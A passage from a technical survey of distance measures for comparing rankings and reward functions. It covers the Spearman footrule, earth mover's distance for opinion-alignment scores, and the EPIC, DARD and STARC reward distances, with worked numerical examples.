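Nurmi found a second problem with the footrule method. Gaining support can make an option lose. In an example with fifteen voters, B wins at first. Four voters then move B up from third place to second, and A wins instead. This cannot happen under the Kemeny rule or the Borda count.

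These are reasons to be careful about building a target with the footrule, but the ranking with the smallest total footrule has at most twice the smallest possible total Kendall distance. (Its Kendall total is at most its footrule total, which is at most the Kemeny ranking's footrule total, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's Kendall total.) In the eleven-voter example, the two Kendall totals are 15 and 13. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, list this ability to replace a hard problem with an easy one as a benefit of having two equivalent measures.

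Methods based on pairs and methods based on positions may also agree more closely on real rankings than on constructed ones. Duchin and Tapp applied both to more than 1,000 Scottish local elections and frequently got the same central rankings and closely matching groups of voters.

### Axioms for the footrule

Half the footrule satisfies all of Kemeny's axioms for strict orderings except betweenness, which requires distances to add when one ordering lies between two others. For example, B A C lies between A B C and C B A in Kemeny's sense. Its footrule distances to them are 2 and 4, which sum to 6, but the footrule distance between A B C and C B A is 4.

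The footrule has its own axioms. Cook and Seiford wrote each ranking as a list of positions, set out conditions for a distance between such lists, and proved that only one distance meets them. Duchin and Tapp identify the resulting consensus method as the footrule median.

For lists of positions, it is natural to say that y lies between x and z if every item's position in y is between its positions in x and z. The footrule distance from x to z is then always the sum of the distances from x to y and from y to z. By itself, this condition restricts the choice of distance much less than Kemeny's does. For example, no other strict ordering lies between A B C and C B A, since B would have to stay in the middle, so the condition doesn't determine the distance between them. Under Kemeny's definition, other orderings do lie between these two, and the distances between successive orderings add up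 to the total.

Two of the same researchers later worked with pairs. Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*, defined betweenness pair by pair, as Kemeny had, and their axioms gave the Kemeny distance for orderings of all the items. Axioms therefore won't settle the choice of distance for someone who hasn't already decided whether to treat rankings as pairs or as positions.

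The available data may determine the choice of measure. The footrule and rho require every item's position in the target ordering, but most preference datasets for language models contain only one labeled pair per prompt. With two items, F is always twice K, and rho equals Kendall's tau. The measures can disagree only when labelers or a gold reward model have ranked at least three responses to the same prompt.

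## Comparing distributions: earth mover's distance

The footrule adds up how far items move between two rankings. The earth mover's distance, or 1-Wasserstein distance, adds up how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. It suits targets that are distributions rather than single orderings. When people disagree, a target built from their answers gives the share of people who favor each option or ranking.

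Suppose the first distribution puts a share p(i) at each point i, and the second puts q(j) at each point j. The ground distance d(i, j) is the cost of moving one unit of probability from i to j. A transport plan T lists how much moves from each i to each j, so that exactly p(i) leaves i and exactly q(j) arrives at j. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, defines the distance as the cost of the cheapest plan:

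W(p, q) = minimum over T of Σ T(i, j) × d(i, j)

On a line, no search is necessary. If P(k) and Q(k) are the shares at or below the k-th point, at least |P(k) − Q(k)| has to cross the gap above that point, and the cheapest plan moves no more than that. With the points at a₁, a₂ and so on, this gives the formula in *ChronoCulture* (2026), which tests language models' knowledge of cultural change:

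W(p, q) = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)| × (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

For example, suppose people's answers to a four-option question split evenly between options 1 and 2, model X's between 2 and 3, and model Y's between 2 and 4.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

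Total variation, a common alternative, is the share of probability that has to move, regardless of how far. It is 0.5 for both models. Total variation equals the earth mover's distance when the ground distance between any two different options is 1.

### The dual form

The same distance has a second formula, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, which *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (2017) states as follows:

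W(p, q) = maximum over f of (average of f under p − average of f under q)

Here f can be any function that changes no faster than the ground distance, so that |f(i) − f(j)| ≤ d(i, j). Moving probability from i to j changes the average of f by at most d(i, j) per unit moved, so every plan's total distance, weighted by the probability moved, is at least the change in the average. The harder half of the proof shows that for some f, this change equals the smallest such total.

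If someone's utility changes by at most L per unit of ground distance, then replacing p with q changes their expected utility by at most L × W. This bound is the best argument for the earth mover's distance, because it applies to utilities that the evaluator doesn't know. In the example, if the utility of an answer is its option number, the people average 1.5 and model Y averages 3, and the difference of 1.5 equals the distance. But if option 4 is worth 10 and the others nothing, L is 10 and the bound is 15, while the actual difference is only 5. The bound is only useful if the ground distance roughly follows what people care about.

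### Answers on an ordered scale

The best-known use of the distance in this field is in Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans, recorded the probability that each of nine language models gave to each option, and compared these distributions with the respondents' answers. They numbered the N options of a question in order and scored the model as

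1 − W / (N − 1)

where N − 1 is the largest possible distance. Model X would score 0.67 and model Y 0.5. The alignment score is the average over all questions. On most topics, the models agreed with the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

Santurkar and colleagues chose this distance because survey options usually have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all", but the total variation distance is the same for both models. Later papers that use the same score for other populations include *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) and *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers Asian public opinion.

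The distance also detects models that match only the average. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that put 90% of its probability on 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, while the people it was simulating gave widely spread answers and 37% of them chose 10. If half of a population chose 1 and half chose 10, a model that always answered 5 would be half a point from their average, but its earth mover's distance would be 4.5 out of a possible 9.

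The choice between earth mover's distance and total variation can change the conclusion. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had language models answer survey questions as members of various groups. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, came closer to the human answers by both measures than versions further trained as assistants. But compared with a uniform reference, which gives every option the same probability, the base models came closer in 20 of 21 comparisons by earth mover's distance and only 11 by total variation. They often put probability near the right options without getting the shares right. By contrast, *Speak vs. Know* (2026), which compares ways of getting a distribution of answers out of a language model, reached the same conclusion when it repeated its analysis with earth mover's distance in place of total variation.

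### How high is a high score?

A model can get a high alignment score even if its answers carry no information about public opinion. On the 59 economics questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the uniform reference was on average 0.58 steps from the human answers, which with four options is an alignment score of 0.81. The scores that Santurkar and colleagues report for five ideological groups run from 0.66 to 0.82, and few are above 0.81. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes a score of 0.8 much less impressive. The same small base model, ada, had the highest score with all five groups, from very conservative to very liberal. Its answers can hardly have matched the opinions of all five, but a model can get such a result by spreading probability over many options.

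Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, make a similar criticism based on 43 models' answers to 25 questions from a US census survey. Many models favored whichever answer was labeled "A". Averaged over different orders of the options, the models' answers tended toward uniform. The models then seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence rather than earth mover's distance, but found the same pattern in surveys that earlier studies had used.

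The objection also applies to reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every answer to Pew questions, then converted the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each option's probability proportional to e^score. How closely the results matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of demographic groups by closeness of match was largely consistent across models, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.67. The overall level is hard to interpret because the softmax depends on how spread out the scores are. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the top option 64% of the probability, but dividing them all by ten reduces its share to 29% without changing the ordering. The consistent ranking of groups is more informative, though some of that consistency could come from groups whose answers are close to uniform.

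Small samples tend to inflate the distance. Two samples from the same population almost never match exactly, so the distance between them is almost always above zero, even though the true distance is zero. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeatedly split 85 people at random into two halves. The halves were typically 0.05 apart on one psychological scale and 0.03 on another, as a fraction of the scale's length. Hung warns that the usual bootstrap intervals don't remove this bias, and proposes a permutation test, in which the evaluator repeatedly reassigns people to the two groups at random and checks whether the real distance is larger than the resulting distances.

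### Are the options evenly spaced?

Numbering the options 1 to 4 assumes that the steps between them are equal. Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, point out that this assumption has no empirical basis. They studied a Danish website that matches voters with the candidates whose answers to 29 questions are closest to theirs. Doubling the steps from "agree" to "strongly agree" and from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" changed the top match for 37.7% of simulated voters.

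The website has no neutral option, but its developers left a gap for one in the scale, so "agree" and "disagree" are two steps apart. With consecutive numbering, they are only one step apart, so if everyone agrees with a statement, a model that strongly agrees gets the same score as one that disagrees, which seems wrong.

Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing. Model X is closer than model Y however the options are spaced, because Y's distance equals X's plus half the gap between options 3 and 4. More generally, if one model's cumulative shares are at least as close to the people's as the other model's at every step, it is no further away under any spacing. An evaluator can check this before having to justify a particular spacing.

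The answer options for other questions have no clear order. Santurkar and colleagues leave out refusals and place a final option such as "about the same" at the average of the others. But in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) count only about 40% of the answer sets in this collection as ordered. They warn that the earth mover's distance may impose an artificial structure on the rest, so they also report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

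### Populations of rankings

Comparing answers one question at a time misses how a person's opinions on different questions are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this on the World Values Survey with two ways of making a language model represent a demographic group. Training the model on text by members of the group matched the answers to individual questions better, while telling the model which group to represent matched the correlations between questions slightly better, though neither method reproduced them well.

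For preferences, the remedy is to keep each person's ranking whole and treat the population as a distribution over rankings. *Dimensionality Reduction and (Bucket) Ranking* (Achab, Korba and Clémençon, 2018) does this, using as its ground distance the Kendall distance, which is the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. Suppose half the people rank three responses A B C and the other half rank them C B A. Any single strict ordering disagrees with exactly half the people on each of the three pairs, so its earth mover's distance from the population is always 1.5.

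When a distribution of people's orderings is compared with a single ordering, all the probability has to move to that ordering, so the earth mover's distance is the average Kendall distance from it to each person's ordering. Achab and colleagues note that the closest single ordering is therefore the Kemeny ranking. If a reward model is judged only by the ordering it induces, the earth mover's distance adds no information beyond counting the pairs that the model and each person order differently.

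Defenders of the earth mover's distance can reply that the mistake is to look for a single target ordering. In a Pew survey cited by *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), 54.8% of respondents said that believing in God is important for being a good person, and 45.2% said that it is not. An evaluator who only checks for the majority answer ignores nearly half of them. The problem can be worse with rankings, because a small shift in opinion can reverse the target. If 51% of people hold A B C and 49% hold C B A, the Kemeny ranking is A B C. If 2% of the people switch from A B C to C B A, the Kemeny ranking becomes C B A, and a reward model that had ranked every pair correctly is now wrong on all of them. The earth mover's distance between the populations before and after the switch is only 0.06. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* shows that a small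 change can also reverse the median ranking when people are almost indifferent between all the items.

That is a convincing argument against a single target for a divided population, but dropping the single target only helps if the reward model can represent division too. One way to do this is to convert its scores into probabilities of rankings. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026) does so with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to full rankings. It draws the top item with probability proportional to e^score, then draws the next from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. If A, B and C have equal scores, all six rankings are equally likely, and the distance from the divided population is 0.67. A reward model with equal scores is therefore much closer to this population than any single ordering is.

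Pairwise labels can't measure that remaining 0.67. Achab and colleagues prove that the earth mover's distance is at least the sum, over all pairs, of the difference between the two populations' probabilities of preferring one item to the other. Here every pair is split evenly in both distributions, so the sum is zero. If each person labels only one pair, the pooled labels look the same whether the population consists of two opposed camps or of people with every possible ranking, no matter how many people take part. To tell these populations apart, an evaluator has to collect longer rankings from each person.

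The choice of ground distance matters here as well. Under the footrule, A B C is at distance 2 from the divided population and B A C is at distance 3, so an ordering that matches one camp exactly is closer to the population than an ordering between the two camps. Under the Kendall distance, both orderings are equally far from the population.

### Histograms of reward scores

A reward model also produces a distribution of scores. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) plots the scores that various reward models give to one-word answers when asked what the greatest thing ever is. The histograms differ greatly in scale and range. The earth mover's distance measures how far a reward model's histogram is from its target's, but it fails as a test of whether the two agree.

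The table reuses M1, M2 and the four responses A to D, whose target rewards are 10, 9, 1 and 0. M4 reverses the whole ordering, and M5 doubles every target reward.

| Model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Kendall's tau | Histogram distance | Average gap per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9, 10, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M2 | 10, 1, 9, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| M4 | 0, 1, 9, 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| M5 | 20, 18, 2, 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

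M1, M2 and M4 all use the target's four numbers, so their histograms are identical to the target's. Only M5, which ranks every response correctly, is at a positive distance. Rescaling the scores would fix the result for M5 but not for M4, because a histogram doesn't show which response received which score. The footrule does depend on this, since each item has to move to its own place in the other ranking. If any item could fill any place, the footrule would always be zero.

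The histogram distance cannot exceed the average gap between each response's score and its own target reward, because matching each response with itself is one of the allowed transport plans. A large distance therefore proves that the scores differ from the target rewards, but a small distance is no evidence that they agree.

Cummins found that matching the distribution of people's scores can be only loosely related to ranking those people correctly. The study used language models, in 252 combinations of model and settings, to simulate the 85 people's answers to the two psychological scales. On one scale, the combinations that matched the distribution of scores better also tended to rank the people better, with a correlation of −0.39 between distance and ranking accuracy. On the other, the correlation was −0.04, so the distance was practically no help in predicting ranking accuracy.

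Comparing the scores response by response avoids this problem, but the average gap, like Euclidean distance, penalizes harmless rescaling, so it puts M5 further from the target than M2.

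## Comparing reward values: Pearson distance, EPIC, DARD and STARC

The distances in this family compare the values that two reward functions assign, after removing differences that don't affect which policies rank higher. Computing them requires the target's reward values, not only its ordering. The values matter because a policy is a lottery over outcomes, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how lotteries over them rank.

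Let M6 be the reward model that scores responses A to D as 10, 2, 1 and 0, where the target rewards are 10, 9, 1 and 0. M6 ranks the responses correctly but can still reverse the order of two policies, as the first example with policies showed.

Very few reward functions order all policies as the target does. Under the target, always giving B is worth as much as giving A 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. Any reward function with the same ordering must also value these two policies equally, so its score for B must lie nine tenths of the way from D's score to A's, and its score for C must lie one tenth of the way by the same argument. The scores of A and D therefore determine the other two, and the reward function must be the target multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

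### From differences to correlations

The L2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between scores. It counts both of those harmless changes as errors, so M5, with its doubled rewards, is further from the target than M2. It can also be tiny when it should be large. For example, if the target's rewards are divided by 100, the distance between the resulting rewards and their exact negatives is only 0.27.

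The Pearson correlation avoids both problems by subtracting each reward function's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The target's scores differ from their mean by 5, 4, −4 and −5, and M1's differ from theirs by 4, 5, −4 and −5. The products of the paired differences sum to 81, and the squares in each list sum to 82, so the correlation is 81/82, or 0.988. For M2 it is 18/82, or 0.220. The Pearson distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation.

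| Model | Scores for A, B, C, D | Kendall distance | L2 distance | Correlation | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9, 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.988 | 0.08 |
| M2 | 10, 1, 9, 0 | 1 | 11.3 | 0.220 | 0.62 |
| M5 | 20, 18, 2, 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 1 | 0 |
| M6 | 10, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.753 | 0.35 |

Unlike the Kendall distance and the footrule, the Pearson distance separates M1 from M2. It also puts M6 further from the target than M1, even though only M6 has a perfect ranking.

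The Pearson distance is closely related to a Kendall distance that counts discordant pairs of policies instead of discordant pairs of responses. The difference in value between two policies depends on how their response probabilities differ. If that difference in probabilities is equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that two reward functions order the policies in opposite ways is arccos(ρ)/π. This is 5% for M1, 23% for M6 and 43% for M2.

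Whether this is an improvement depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n depends only on their order, so it would always pick the same response with M6 as with the target, but would sometimes pick a worse one with M1.

### Which changes are harmless?

In robotics and games, the agent receives reward at each step, and more changes to the reward function are harmless. The function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

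Potential shaping gives every state a number Φ, its potential, and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Developers use potential shaping to give an agent hints, such as a bonus for getting closer to the goal. Along a trajectory, the agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses that potential on leaving, so in the long run only −Φ of the starting state remains. No policy can influence the starting state, so shaping shifts the value of all policies by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping.

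Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number.

S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 for reaching one and 0 for the other gives any policy the same expected return as a reward of 5 for each. The reward of an impossible transition can change freely because it doesn't affect the average.

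Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions order all policies in the same way if and only if some combination of shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The result assumes finitely many states and actions.

S′-redistribution can change the ordering of trajectories without changing the ordering of policies. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely next states. With rewards of 10 and 0, the first trajectory ranks above the second, and with 5 and 5 they tie. A rank correlation over trajectories would count this as a disagreement, although no policy can control which next state follows the action. S′-redistribution also depends on the environment, because a change that preserves an action's average reward under one set of transition probabilities can alter it under another.

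Scaling is harmless only if training simply maximizes reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when the objective also rewards randomness in the policy, scaling is the only one of the three that can affect the policy. Scaling also matters under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting language model. If the starting policy gives the four responses equal probability and the penalty has weight 1, optimal training produces A 73% of the time with the target's rewards and 88% of the time with M5's doubled rewards.

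This makes plain L2 distance useful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses the L2 distance between two reward models under the starting policy to bound how much the target reward can differ after such training with one model or the other. An evaluator who plans to adjust the penalty for each reward model should still ignore scale.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these distances for step-by-step rewards, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It has two steps. The first, canonicalization, replaces each reward function with a standard version that is the same however someone has shaped it:

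C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions that the evaluator draws independently at random. The second step is to take the Pearson distance between the two canonicalized rewards over a set of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution.

For example, suppose an agent can move between a hall and a goal room, or stay where it is. It gets a reward of 1 whenever it ends a step in the goal room, and γ is 0.5. A developer then shapes this reward with a potential of 10 for the goal room and 0 for the hall.

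| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Both after canonicalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to goal | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Goal to hall | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Goal to goal | 1 | −4 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward averages 3 over moves out of the hall, −7 over moves out of the goal room, and −2 overall. The canonicalized reward for moving from the hall to the goal room is therefore 6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5. The Pearson distance between the original and shaped rewards is 0.49 without canonicalization and 0 with it.

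EPIC doesn't use the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to states. Gleave and colleagues see this as an advantage because dynamics can change after training. They compare two reward functions for a small grid, Path and Cliff, which have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid a penalized edge. Training an agent on each reward function in the grid without slipping would have suggested that the two were equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret that holds for any dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make.

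A maze experiment shows why that condition matters in practice. Policies trained on two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the target were nearly as good as those trained on the target, while policies trained on two rewards with distances of 0.57 and 0.78 were poor. But Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the target except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. On transitions from a randomly acting agent, Mirage had a distance of only 0.02, the smallest of all, yet the policies trained on it were as bad as the worst of the others. Adding an expert's transitions to the random ones raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixture included the spot more often.

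### DARD

Canonicalization in EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates the reward function on transitions that cannot happen, such as a robot arm jumping across a table. A hand-written reward function may handle these sensibly, but a learned one was not trained on anything like them, so its output there can be close to arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore use a model of the environment to choose the transitions. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, has the same two steps as EPIC, but canonicalizes with

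R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one that it could reach from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the reward model now mostly scores transitions that resemble its training data. In a simulated navigation task and a simulated robot arm task, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did.

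The last term is a compromise because it pairs S′ with S″, and there may be no way to get from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give an example in which the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition, and differ only on impossible ones, have a positive DARD distance even though all policies are equally good under both. They also point out that Wulfe and colleagues prove no bound on regret.

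### STARC

Skalse and colleagues start from the theorem about the three harmless changes, and construct distances that ignore all three. They call them Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, or STARC metrics. Computing one takes three steps:

1. Canonicalize each reward function in a way that removes both shaping and S′-redistribution.
2. Divide the result by its size, as measured by some norm, which removes scaling. (A result of zero stays as it is.)
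3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

For the first step, they suggest picking any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and letting V(s) be the average return it earns from state s. The canonicalized reward is

average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

This quantity is the advantage of action a, which is how much better it is to take a now and then follow the fixed policy than to follow that policy from the start. Averaging over the next state removes S′-redistribution, and the values V act as a potential that cancels any shaping. The advantage can be calculated from samples of the environment without knowing its exact probabilities.

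A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions order all policies the same way. By the triangle inequality, replacing either reward function with another that gives the same ordering never changes the distance. So STARC, like the Kendall distance, is a distance between preference orderings, even though its inputs are reward functions. The items being ordered are all possible policies, and the orderings are those that some reward function can produce.

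### Soundness and completeness

A distance is useful to a developer if a small value guarantees that optimizing the wrong reward does little harm. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average return of a policy under reward functions R₁ and R₂. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as policy π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

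The left side is the loss in reward under R₁ from switching from π₁ to π₂ based on R₂. The bracket is the gap in reward between the best and worst policies under R₁, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap.

Completeness prevents a distance from being large when the worst-case loss is small, whereas soundness ensures that it isn't small when that loss is large. A distance d is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any reward functions R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies loses at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). The full definition also requires the distance to be zero when each reward function gives all policies equal value.

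In the four-response example, the worst case for M1 compares a policy that always gives A with one that gives B 90% of the time and D 10%. Both have an expected reward of 9 under M1, but 10 and 8.1 under the target, so the loss is 19% of the target's range. The worst-case loss is 70% for M6, even though it ranks the responses perfectly, and 89% for M2. The Pearson distance puts the three models in the same order.

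Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a fixed multiple of the other. The second proof is short. Let W be the worst-case loss as a share of the range. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then

L₁ × d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ × d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and swapping their roles gives the other half.

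The STARC paper concludes that nobody should expect to improve on STARC metrics substantially. This is too strong if the purpose is to choose between reward models, because two equivalent distances can disagree about which of two models is closer to the target. The footrule and the Kendall distance can disagree in this way, even though they are always within a factor of two of each other. The paper's theorem does not limit the factor to two, and it can be much larger.

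### Is it a fault to ignore the dynamics?

EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. Suppose two reward functions assign exactly opposite rewards, of around 1 in size, to every transition a robot can make, but the same widely varying rewards, in the hundreds, to transitions it cannot make. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible transitions, the two functions have a correlation close to 1 and an EPIC distance close to 0, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

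This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which grows with the overall size of the target reward, including its values on impossible transitions. Skalse and colleagues instead divide the loss by the range of returns that policies can achieve. This is better for a known environment, because a loss of 1 is serious if the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only 1, however large the rewards for impossible transitions are.

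In EPIC's defense, it needs no knowledge of the dynamics, and the rewards for those jumps will matter if a better robot can make them. Gleave and colleagues also note that no distance can be complete for all environments, because regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect. Skalse and colleagues reply that an evaluator can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will operate, which works if the evaluator can sample from that environment. If not, EPIC's weaker guarantee is still available, but a learned reward model's scores on jumps it never saw in training are poor evidence of what it will do once those jumps are possible.

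### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics, which they made by combining different methods for each of the three steps. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions, and measured how well each pseudometric correlated with regret. They averaged regret over both directions and expressed it as a share of the achievable range.

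| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain L2 | 0.304 |
| L2 after scaling, without canonicalization | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with L2 norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with L1 norms | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. Canonicalization with the fixed policy's values beat EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. Without the scaling step, however, the correlation under the L2 norm fell to 0.146, below that of plain L2 distance.

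The choice of norm also mattered. Correlations for STARC metrics ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although by the theorem the metrics are all equivalent. EPIC's canonicalization reached 0.830 with norms that weight each transition by its probability, but fell to 0.052 with an unsuitable pair of norms. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a distance that is not a STARC metric, because it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. It also used probability weights, which give impossible transitions zero weight. Much of STARC's lead over the original EPIC may therefore come from ignoring rewards for impossible transitions.

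The test may also have favored EPIC. About 84% of the transitions in these environments were practically impossible. To get pairs at various distances, Skalse and colleagues moved from one random reward function to another in 16 equal steps, so the rewards on impossible transitions converged at the same rate as the rest. There is no reason to expect a learned reward model to converge on transitions missing from its training data.

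A second experiment used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, where the evaluator has to estimate STARC from samples. The distance here ranges from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart.

| Reward compared with the target | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The target with random shaping | 0.90 |
| The target plus a second, less important goal | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
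| The negative of the target | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be 0 and is too high, while the last should be 2 and is too low. Noise that weakens every correlation would move both toward 1.41, as happened here. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise in the estimates always adds to the distance, but that cannot be the whole explanation because the last distance is too low. An estimated distance like this can be used to rank reward models, but using it in a bound on regret would be a mistake.

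### Missing transitions

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses datasets that contain rewards for only a few transitions. On a 10-by-10 grid, an agent that can only step to a neighboring square can make fewer than 400 of the at least 10,000 conceivable transitions. EPIC's averages assume that nearly all conceivable transitions are available. In a small example where canonicalization should always return the same value, EPIC's results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

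Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over next states that actually follow in the data, and adds four more averages so that shaping still cancels. They tested it by using reward functions to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, in settings that included StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and more accurate than DARD in 24. Its lead was clearest for hand-specified rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped.

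Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these experiments. They object that it requires value functions, which can take about as much computation to estimate as training a policy, the step that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. The objection is somewhat persuasive for large environments, and the Reacher estimates suggest that approximate values can also be inaccurate. But evaluating one fixed policy is still simpler than optimizing a new policy for every reward model, and without a direct comparison it is unclear which distance works better on sparse data.

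Researchers have also started to use these distances as training objectives. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) uses EPIC this way to fit a reward model for robot tasks. Evaluators should check such a model with a different measure, since training will make its EPIC distance low on similar data.

### One prompt, one response

For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, most of this machinery disappears. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode then ends. The prompt and response fully determine what comes next, so there is no luck to redistribute. If the end state has potential zero, shaping subtracts Φ(x) from the score of every response to prompt x. That is an arbitrary offset for each prompt, and canonicalization only has to remove it:

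canonicalized score = r(x, y) − average score of the policy's responses to x

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves the same offset undetermined, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes.

Skipping this step can make a correlation misleading. Suppose there are two prompts, each with four responses like A to D, and both the target and the reward model score everything 100 points higher on the second prompt. M4, which reverses the ranking on both prompts, then has a correlation of 0.98 with the target across all eight responses. If only the reward model has the offset, M5 has a correlation of about 0.18, even though it ranks the responses to each prompt correctly. Without the offsets, M4's correlation is −1 and M5's is 1.

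EPIC's formula would also remove the offset, but it draws actions independently of states. Taken literally, it would average over responses written for other prompts, which few reward models can score sensibly. STARC averages only over responses that a policy gives to the same prompt.

Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt. The training method GRPO does this within each group of sampled responses, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does it when correcting rewards for length. In a distance, this division discards how much each prompt matters. Suppose the two possible responses are worth 10 and 0 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. A policy that gets only the first prompt right is far better than one that gets only the second right, but the two policies tie after division by each prompt's standard deviation. STARC therefore uses a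 single scale for all prompts.

Using that single scale assumes that a point of reward means the same thing on every prompt, which may be false for a learned model. Bradley-Terry scores reflect how consistently people prefer one response to another, and people may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference but disagree about an important one.

### When nobody knows the target's values

All these distances require numerical reward values from the target. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards. The pairwise labels in most preference datasets are not enough to compute a Pearson correlation.

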